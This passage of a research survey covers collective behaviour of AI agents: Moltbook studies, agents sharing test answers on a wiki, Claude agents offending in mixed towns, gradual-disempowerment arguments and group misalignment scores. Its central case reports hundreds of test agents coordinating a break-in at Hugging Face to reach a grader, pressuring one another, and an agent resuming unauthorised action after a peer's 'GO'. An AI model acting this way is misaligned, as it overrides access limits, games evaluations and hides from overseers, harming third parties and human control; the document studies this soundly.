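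Auber proposes repeating the experiment with the scores hidden. It would also help to show agents a random ranking. If the top-ranked agents still attracted as many followers, the hierarchy would come from the displayed ranking and not from skill at prediction.

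## Do such effects appear in large or deployed populations of agents?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided what each agent could see, gave it little or no memory, and asked for a single letter, word or opinion. Deployed agents search the web, run programs, keep notes and have tasks to finish. A task might make them harder to sway, because they have more than each other to attend to. They can also act on whatever the group settles on.

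Several records of large or deployed populations of AI agents appeared in 2026. Most are observations rather than experiments, so it is hard to tell why the agents behave alike. They may be influencing one another, or they may share the same training or face the same incentives.

### Social networks for AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit whose users are AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed its first eight months, in which about 185,000 active agents wrote 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Much of this activity resembles that of a human forum. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most get hardly any, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But upvotes rise more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit, where posts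 with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, they have only about six times as many. The researchers tested and ruled out four explanations for this difference, including downvotes and the standing of the author.

Moltbook's resemblance to human forums is weak evidence that its agents form anything like a society. The site copies Reddit's design, and a feed that shows popular posts to more readers will make attention unequal whether the readers are humans or agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) notes that such similarities may come from a platform's rules rather than from anything its users have in common. It also finds that Moltbook's interaction network scales like human ones overall but has a markedly different internal organisation.

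A bigger difficulty is that people were heavily involved. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Spam bots had also flooded a small number of threads, which held about half of all the comments collected. De Marzo and colleagues excluded these threads.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Moltbook's standard software wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li therefore took regular posting as a sign that an agent was running by itself, and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in a two-week period, 15 percent looked autonomous, 55 percent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Moltbook had become famous for posts in which agents founded a religion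 and declared hostility to humanity. Li traced six such viral episodes, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

Timing is an imperfect guide to human involvement. An agent might post irregularly because it only occasionally finds something to answer, and an agent that posts on schedule could be following a manifesto its owner wrote into its instructions. Li found no link between an agent's timing and promotional language or other signs of human involvement in its posts. But agents with irregular timing were much more common than usual among the first to return after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This supports Li's reading, since those owners were evidently paying attention.

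Owners also influence agents without prompting them. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The owners interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly shaped the material and general direction of their agents' posts, not the individual posts. De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was too much activity for people to have controlled each interaction. That is probably right, but a person with 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, may need only one set of instructions to influence them all.

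However, the instructions don't fully explain the agents' behavior. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that they matched their declared personas only weakly. They responded strongly to social rewards and picked up the norms of the communities where they posted, as the laboratory studies would suggest, but they rarely held real conversations.

Human involvement is less of a problem on Chirper.ai, an older network where people write a short description of an agent and the platform runs it. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) covers a year of its activity, from May 2023 to April 2024. A language model rated each agent's weekly posts from 0, for the most masculine-sounding language, to 100, for the most feminine. Many agents' scores fluctuated considerably from week to week. Yet in every week,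 agents tended to follow others with similar scores, far more than in randomised versions of the network.

This could happen because agents choose to follow similar accounts, or because they start writing like the accounts they already follow. Fadaei and colleagues found both, mostly at different times. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5 percent. Between weeks 33 and 48, agents' scores shifted modestly towards the average of the agents they followed.

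The shift is the better evidence of a collective effect, because the agents changed. The analysis also controls for each agent's usual style and for anything that affected all agents in the same week. But the researchers didn't systematically analyse what the posts were about, so agents with a shared interest may just have been reacting to the same topics.

### Strangers on a wiki

The agents on the small public wiki mentioned earlier had a task, so they resemble working agents more than the agents on a social network do. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on timed series of questions about public statistics, and the agents discovered that they could edit a few German wikis. Without being asked to cooperate, agents that had reached a later question wrote down the earlier ones with their answers so that others on the same task could prepare.

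De Marzo and colleagues analysed the 1,201 usernames used to write on pages about the test. A typical username was active for about two hours, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards, so anything one batch passed on to the next had to go through the pages.

Agents looking for a place to write could consult a list of recent edits, and they picked each page roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 edits. The number of agents that had already used a page made little difference. Pages became crowded because each new edit put them back at the top of the list, where the next agent would see them. The researchers simulated agents that started a new page 26 percent of the time and otherwise picked a recent edit at random. In the simulation, 2.8 percent of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 percent on the real wiki. Crowding can therefore occur without agents judging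 which pages are useful, and it is not evidence that they agreed on where to meet.

The wording of the messages makes it possible to separate training from influence, at least roughly. Agents mostly copied the page, as noted earlier, but when two forms competed, they sometimes used one that the page didn't show. De Marzo and colleagues describe this with the formula

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

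Here ρ is the share of form A on the page, μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B when the page shows only A. The sum of μ_A and μ_B measures how much agents follow their own habits instead of copying the page. This sum averaged 0.28 for typographic habits, such as capital letters, and 0.09 for terms that agents coined on the wiki, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question.

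The formula also shows how slowly such copying erases an early lead. If a page keeps everything written on it, the expected gap between its mix of forms and the mix that the agents' habits favour shrinks in proportion to n^(−s), where n is the number of uses and s is the sum. For typographic habits, the gap halves once the page has about 12 times as many uses. For coined terms, it takes about 2,000 times as many, and no page came close to that. The first agents to name something therefore more or less decide what others will call it, even without the tipping points of the conformity experiments.

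Shared training doesn't explain why each page was fairly consistent while different pages used different forms. The task might explain some of this, since agents using the same statistics could have had the same reason to write numbers in a certain way, but that seems unlikely for "R4" and "#4". The researchers infer from the copying rule that anyone who wrote on the wiki early could have steered later agents, but they did not test this by planting a message. They also know only what was on display, not what each agent read.

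### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier happened in July 2026, during another OpenAI test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, but some found a way to leave each other messages on a shared system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent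 of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent stuck on an impossible task started the message board by asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

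The agents also developed customs. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and others often complied. At least two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list had grown too long, and the idea gradually caught on, partly because agents copied each other. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination still often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work, and one announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead.

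Because the results could help others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, who were usually agents with little budget left. The recruiters pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. This rise resembles the jumps in the conformity experiments, but the discovery also gave every agent a new reason to join, regardless of what the others did. To tell whether the agents were conforming, researchers would have to compare those that only heard about the discovery with those that also saw others joining.

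The two main accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check this classification closely, and the two motives are often hard to tell apart. Either way, the attack was pointless, because most of the agents already had the right code and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it.

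It is not entirely clear who discovered the activity first. OpenAI first said in July that its security team had discovered it internally. According to the August account, the alert that led to the investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. The account also says that a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

### Did it take a group?

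The tendencies of individual agents can explain much of what happened. OpenAI found that probing the test environment for ways to cheat and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes the communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. The test then gave many agents an impossible task and no safe way to give up. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 percent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, although that set made up only 22 percent of the test. A thousand copies of a model with these tendencies might all try to cheat without influencing each other.

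OpenAI's later tests also support this reading. Adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test by a factor of more than 100.

Two observations support a collective explanation. The agents achieved more together, and messages changed what some of them were willing to do. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. A lone agent could not have benefited from some of the experiments, because they required an agent to give up its own task and leave the results to others.

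OpenAI describes an agent that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoned that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. Agents could also restrain one another. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

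Training and impossible tasks probably explain why so many agents were inclined to cheat, but not why an agent that had stopped for good reasons started again. OpenAI also treats this relapse as a flaw in the individual model, and is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That may well help, but a tester could easily miss the flaw by examining an agent with no peers to hear from. Running the same model on the same tasks with all communication blocked would show how much the board added to the harm.

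It is less clear that the board was an agent with goals of its own. When one way of fooling the grader failed, the group tried others, as an agent with that goal would. But nearly all the members wanted to fool the grader, so their individual goals could explain this. The agents that gave up their own tasks are better evidence, because the board's aims seem to predict their behaviour better than their own prospects do. Even so, some of them judged that they had little left to lose, and training to cooperate could have made them helpful to any peer that asked.

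METR's description of an organised collective also calls for some caution. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR warns that this model, which had also taken part in the attack, may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### Claude among strangers

In 2026, the company Emergence AI ran simulated towns that placed the same model among different neighbours, a comparison missing from the Hugging Face case. Claude agents committed no crimes in towns of only Claude agents, but committed some in towns they shared with other models. Claude's training was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference alone.

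This still doesn't establish that the mixed towns had developed a criminal culture. An agent that steals after a neighbour robs it may be responding to its own situation, much as it would after an accidental loss. The result could also be due to chance, since there were very few runs and the naming games showed that a few early encounters can lead identical groups to different outcomes. The company also ran the simulations itself, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it to decide which models can safely work together.

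## Could institutions slip from human control without any single AI rebelling?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules, and investigators could work out when the attack began and which agents joined it. People could also lose control without anything so visible. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work they depended on. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and three colleagues described it in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to seize power. It has four premises:

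1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and consent.
2. AI can do the work, and can make the consent unnecessary.
3. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people with AI.
4. When people lose influence over one of these systems, they find it harder to correct the others.

If all of this is true, human influence could shrink until people can't win it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might still be numerous and prosperous. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to restore their influence, so a country that hands decisions to AI but could take them back doesn't meet the definition.

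The case for gradual disempowerment is a causal story about institutions, supported by history, economics and the plausibility of each step. By contrast, the researchers who studied conformity measured how agents respond to a majority and used the measurements to predict which groups would get stuck.

### The economy

Companies pay people for work they need done, and people spend their wages on what they want, so human wants largely decide what the economy produces. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which machines do every valuable task better than people. Wages then make up a falling share of income, and owners of capital receive the rest. Inequality grows by default, because each person can sell only their own labour but can own any number of shares or data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that people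 who start with little would find it increasingly difficult to catch up by working hard.

Competition can cause institutions to slip from human control even if nobody wants that. Suppose one retailer lets an AI system choose suppliers and set prices, while its rival has managers approve every decision. If the AI's decisions are equally good and much faster, the rival has to copy the first retailer or lose customers. The rival's owner may want to keep the managers but be unable to afford them.

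*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) offers a formal model. It defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people, and assumes that the human wage w falls exponentially as AI takes over:

w = w₀ e^(−λL)

Here L is the fraction of labour that AI does, w₀ is the wage before AI, and λ measures how quickly AI displaces people. If λ were 3, the wage would fall to 22 percent of its original level once AI did half the labour.

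The exponential curve is an assumption, and the eventual collapse of human power follows from defining power as a share of labour income. Once people do no work, that share is zero, however much they own. By this measure, a retired investor with a billion dollars in AI shares has no economic power. The model therefore describes how workers lose their leverage, but it can't show whether owners lose control too, the point critics dispute most.

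### Culture

People learn from their culture what to want and whom to trust. Until now, a society whose beliefs ruined its workers would have fallen behind its neighbours, so the cultures that lasted mostly kept people alive and productive. If machines did the work, a society could grow richer while its culture made its people miserable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical online notes, calls this one of the best points in the 2025 paper. AI systems could also come to produce most of what people read and watch, and competition would favour content that held their attention.

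*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that loss of human control begins in culture, because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it says that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised political debate and shifted elections. The size of these effects is disputed, and even large effects wouldn't show that people have lost the ability to correct them.

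In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in individual conversations, using 1.5 million that people had with Anthropic's Claude over about a week in December 2025. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both this study and the 2025 paper. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second rated how far each remaining conversation might lead the user astray, for example by confirming a delusion or writing a series of romantic messages that the user sends word for word. The researchers did not see the users' text.

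About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and 0.048 percent showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted view. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations with severe potential daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

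In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This result bears most directly on gradual disempowerment, because a company that trains its models on such ratings, or competes for users, has a reason to keep the behaviour. Such conversations also became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient check because the scale had only four levels.

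Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if they believe false things, or if their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. By this definition, a citizen who understood that her government ignored her would still be empowered. The study measures something different from influence over institutions, but one of its examples shows how the two could be related. In it, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write a comment to the authorities. If the comment misrepresents what the person thinks, the authorities learn less about what citizens want. One such comment hardly matters, but if most comments were like this, public consultation would stop working without anyone having abolished it.

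### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. AI that obeyed the dictator could remove that need. A similar need protects democracies, because a leader who ignored a lost election would need many officials to go along with it.

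Money is another source of leverage. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year (an invented figure), mostly by taxing wages. Then AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies instead.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 70 | 10 |
| Revenue from AI companies | 10 | 70 |
| Other revenue | 20 | 20 |
| Loss if a tenth of workers leave | 7 | 1 |
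| Loss if AI companies move a tenth of their business abroad | 1 | 7 |

Total revenue is the same, so schools and hospitals needn't suffer at first. But the finance minister now has to worry much less about upsetting workers and much more about upsetting AI companies. A general strike, which would once have cut off most of the government's income, would now barely reduce it. If AI also runs the tax office and patrols the streets, there are fewer officials who could refuse an order.

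Elections can continue through all this. A party that promised to double the tax on AI companies might win, but once in office it would have to deal with companies that could build their next data centres abroad. A state that depends on oil revenue is in a stronger position to tax, because companies can't move the oil to another country.

### The comparison with oil states

*Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI, compares such a government with rentier states, which get most of their income from natural resources and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens are comparatively well off but have little say in how they are governed. Their situation is closer to what gradual disempowerment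 might look like.

A token tax would also make the state depend on AI for revenue. Its supporters want it passed early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens. To work as intended, the tax would have to keep benefiting citizens after those reasons weakened.

In his 2024 interview, before the paper came out, Kulveit explained the comparison in terms of bargaining power. People can demand more in return when they are their country's main resource than when that resource is diamonds or oil. Wiens (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of bargaining between a state and its citizens, in which resource income can make a government less responsive by reducing its need to collect revenue from them.

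Filan objected that Norway has a lot of oil and Australia has enormous mines, yet both are democracies that work well. Kulveit had the impression that such countries typically had decent institutions before they had the resource money, and that the order may matter. He still expected resource-rich countries to be less democratic on average, and didn't think single countries were strong evidence either way.

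Norway's history fits this reply. By the time it found oil in the North Sea, it had long had wide suffrage and a strong labour movement. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* describes several studies suggesting that resource-rich democracies are more likely than less democratic countries to manage their resources prudently, but it warns that many studies of the subject have methodological problems. Countries with good institutions differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to tell what the institutions themselves achieved.

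If good institutions have to come first, the comparison is partly reassuring, because many countries already have them and don't yet live on revenue from AI. However, oil never replaced most Norwegian workers. They kept staffing the state, paying taxes on their wages and joining unions, and Norway's institutions relied on this human work, which AI might remove. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large inflow of outside money, but not that it can survive when the government needs hardly anyone's labour.

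### How one loss could lead to another

The fourth premise depends on strong coupling between the interfaces, which the Prague group already emphasised in 2022. In the example above, the government might relax its rules to keep the AI companies from leaving. Companies would then adopt AI faster, wages would fall further, and the government would depend even more on AI revenue. If AI systems also wrote most of the news, voters might see the changes as progress, or hear little about them.

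*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical cascade around 2049. AI systems that manage purchasing and investment send more and more resources to industries that serve machines. When an industry that serves people visibly collapses, the government rushes out emergency relief but does nothing about the slow loss of people's economic role. Elections continue, and representatives approve what the algorithms recommend.

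Whether feedback runs away or levels off depends on its strength. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). Suppose AI lowers it by 0.1, and the weakened checks then cause further losses, each half as large as the one before. The losses would add up to 0.2. If each loss were 80 percent of the one before, the total would be 0.5. At anything above 90 percent, people would eventually have no influence left. The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't include an estimate of how much political influence people lose when, say, wages fall from 60 to 50 percent of national income.

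Coupling can also protect people. Well-informed voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies, and the money can pay for schools and independent newspapers that keep voters well informed. The three systems mostly serve people today, so feedback between them could just as easily keep them doing so. The argument therefore requires both that the systems influence one another and that competition, or something else, pushes them in the wrong direction harder than people push back.

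### Could the owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose power in this way, but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if the systems did earn wages, people could tax them. The owners could have AI invest their money and warn them of danger, and their spending would influence what culture AI produced. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would also be a small enough group to coordinate. The guess in the notes is that, assuming people have solved the alignment of individual systems, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

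Kulveit replied in the comments that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks the argument still works if it means that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He agrees that the argument would fail if aligned AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that is a much higher standard.

He also doubted that owning property would be enough, because property rights last only while a state enforces them. His critic asked why this would matter more than it does today, when all property already depends on the state. Another commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit pointed out that money doesn't always buy cultural influence. In his view, anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money have influenced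 the opinions of the world's richest man.

Kulveit's deeper objection is to the idea that a few dozen people control states and large companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution, which fits his view of institutions as superagents. If a government's AI systems are aligned with the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems are aligned with the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

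The critic asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's reply doesn't settle either question. An institution's official aims often differ from what its incentives reward, so the outcome would depend heavily on which of the two its AI systems learned.

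Kulveit used the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to show how formal power can become empty. In the thirteenth century, the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Today officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say. A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. The example therefore supports the claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that the power slips away unnoticed.

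The same commenter offered a better parallel for the cultural part of the argument. In eighteenth-century France, most of the best writers were commoners. Aristocrats read them, and some became convinced that they should give up power. AI systems that wrote the most engaging books and films might likewise persuade people to hand over control. But the French court put up with Voltaire's hostility because wit was scarce, whereas with AI even a small group could probably produce equally engaging arguments for keeping people in charge.

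*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case against its own position. In this scenario, AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and hundreds of companies and several blocs of countries compete to use them. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use systems that spend more than 99 percent of their resources on things of no value to people. The leaders could agree to stop, but each country would want proof that the other's AI will keep its promises. That would require one country's AI to inspect the other's training data and code, which the other would refuse because the inspector might pass on its secrets.

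The notes describe this scenario as coherent and more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. It depends on AI systems that partly pursue aims of their own. If every AI did what its owner wanted, that would more naturally lead to rule by a small group of people. The two outcomes might feel much the same to everyone else, but the remedies differ, because people can at least identify the members of a small ruling group, appeal to them or try to remove them.

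Delegating decisions can help people get more of what they want, as hiring a good lawyer usually does. According to the notes, a well-aligned AI could help a country in the same way. But a client can dismiss a lawyer, and handing decisions to AI is much riskier if people can't judge its work or manage without it.

### Would people go along with it?

*Gradual Disempowerment* is one of several theories in which AI risk builds up slowly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, also from 2025, describes smaller harms that accumulate and interact, including manipulation, surveillance, attacks on computer systems, economic disruption and violations of rights. In her account, these harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a different ending, in which institutions may keep running very efficiently but no longer serve people.

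Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out too much of society. They include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it down. In Jedlička's view, they portray people as onlookers watching their own decline, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to limit the use of AI in film and television.

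Jedlička also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might absorb job losses better than the United States, and China's government could control how quickly AI spreads. People who depend on AI for their living would defend it, and those who lose their jobs would fight it. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrived.

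These are real gaps, but the historical examples support the objection less than they seem to. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The writers' strike was much more successful because the studios needed writers. The argument for gradual disempowerment is that this kind of need will disappear. Strikes are therefore good evidence that people can resist now, but weaker evidence that they could after AI had taken over most work. People would have to win lasting protections while their work was still needed.

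Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution but assume that AI-enhanced security forces could prevent it. Jedlička calls their treatment of conflict peripheral, but accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Neither side specifies how strong resistance would have to be, or how early it would have to start. Regional differences would help only if countries that kept people in charge could survive competition with countries that didn't. That seems easier for a large trading bloc than for a small country with hostile neighbours.

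The slowness of the process may also help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them deal with it. The 2049 scenario offers a possible reply, which is that governments respond well to a bank failure or a factory closure but badly to something that gets slightly worse every year. If people's leverage declines while they wait, they will understand the problem better but have less power to fix it.

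### An ordinary political problem?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is less pessimistic. It argues that someone will receive the gains from automation, and that governments can redistribute them, starting with people who lose their jobs. It also argues that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment are political, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If so, "gradual disempowerment" is a new term for familiar problems such as inequality, lobbying and unaccountable bureaucracy.

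*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests one political remedy. The state would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a yearly vote. This would help if parliament became unwilling to fund payments, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could still repeal the law or take the money.

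Retired people are a hopeful example because their votes carry a lot of influence even though most of them no longer work. Governments in rich democracies protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. But younger people fund and staff those governments, and a government that cancelled an election would have to face them too. No democracy has yet operated with machines earning the revenue, collecting the taxes and guarding the parliament, so we don't know how much influence votes would have under those conditions.

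## How could the alignment of a whole group be measured and improved?

There is no measure of how much control citizens still have over a state. For smaller groups, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a misalignment score that can cover people as well as AI systems. Because people are often misaligned with one another, the score depends on which agents are in the group and what they are dealing with, rather than measuring an AI against humanity in general.

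### A score for conflicting goals

The score covers one or more problem areas, such as buying food. In each area, an agent has at most one goal, and a weight w from 0 to 1 expresses how much the agent cares about the area. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, which is 0 if the goals are fully compatible and 1 if they rule each other out. The misalignment between two agents is

c × √(w₁w₂)

The group's score in an area is the average over all pairs of agents, and its overall score is the average over all areas.

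One example has three agents: a customer, a shop and the recommender system in the shop's app. When the customer orders groceries, the three agents' goals hardly conflict, and the score is 0.09. Their goals conflict more over household goods, because the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to clear its stock, and the recommender's goal is the largest possible order.

| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Misalignment |
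|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Shop and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26, but the two separate scores are more useful, because they show where the trouble is.

A low score can be misleading when a group contains many similar AI systems. Suppose the shop runs ten copies of the recommender instead of one. The customer now faces ten systems promoting impulse purchases, yet the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.15 because most pairs consist of two copies with the same goal. Counting only the pairs that include the customer would raise the score from 0.51 to 0.66. Kierans and colleagues treat the equal weighting of pairs as an assumption that users can drop, and users should probably drop it when they are assessing safety.

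Adding problem areas can hide misalignment in the same way. In a second example, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the problem areas are eight kinds of incident that a driving simulator penalises. If the car and the pedestrian conflict completely in every area, the misalignment over hitting the pedestrian is 0.70, but the average over all eight areas is only 0.21 because the pedestrian cares little about stop signs or the car's speed.

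The inputs are also partly guesswork. The car's weights come from the simulator's penalties, but the pedestrian's are estimates. Kierans and colleagues leave open how to find out an agent's goals.

### Testing the group itself

The score describes a group at one moment. If 50 agents are stuck on an option they lean against, and a tester treats each agent's stated option as its goal, the score is zero. To find out whether a group can get stuck, a tester has to run it with different sizes, starting opinions and networks, all of which affected where groups ended up in the experiments and models described earlier.

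This takes many runs. A team that fails one time in 20 has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten runs without a failure, and testers need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Testing every combination of three sizes, three starting mixes and three networks would then take almost 1,600 runs. Testers can avoid some of these runs by measuring single agents first, because the majority force and bias indicate which groups could have a second lasting state, and a fitted rule such as the three-coupling model can forecast how often teams will reverse their first majority.

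A test also needs a definition of failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes GovSim, a test in which agents have to manage a shared resource without exhausting it. Of 15 models, including GPT-4o, even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. These models are now old, but the test has the advantage that failure means running out of the resource, so researchers don't have to determine what the agents really want.

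Darius and colleagues, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, also offer a catalogue of what could go wrong. It contains 17 risks in seven categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 | Agents that can't exchange enough information get in each other's way |
| Start-up | 1 | An early mistake spreads, and later decisions build on it |
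| Limit | 4 | Different agents gradually converge on the same harmful behaviour |
| Exit | 1 | Some agents stop trusting the system and leave it |
| Coalition-building | 3 | A small group of agents steers all the others |
| Resource management | 2 | Agents use a shared resource inefficiently |
| Complexification | 3 | Individually safe agents form an unsafe system |

Some of these risks come from earlier studies and others from two imagined scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about a welfare office. The welfare scenario draws on a real Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. In it, one department's software labels a citizen high-risk. Other departments use similar data and software, so they reach the same verdict and take it as confirmation. The citizen faces more checks and stops applying for benefits. The software then counts the drop in applications as a drop in need, and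 the budget shrinks.

The welfare scenario shows why a tester should follow a system over time, not just check single decisions. The catalogue is less helpful for setting priorities because it doesn't estimate how likely each risk is and leaves prevention to future work. Its last category partly restates the general claim that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, which gives a tester nothing specific to look for.

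### Questioning the agents

Researchers can ask language-model agents why they acted as they did and get an answer, which they can't do with the parts of a magnet. The agents also usually communicate in ordinary language that people can read. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conversable Complexity* that this makes groups of agents unusually easy to interpret for systems of such complexity. The paper comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, and reports no new experiments.

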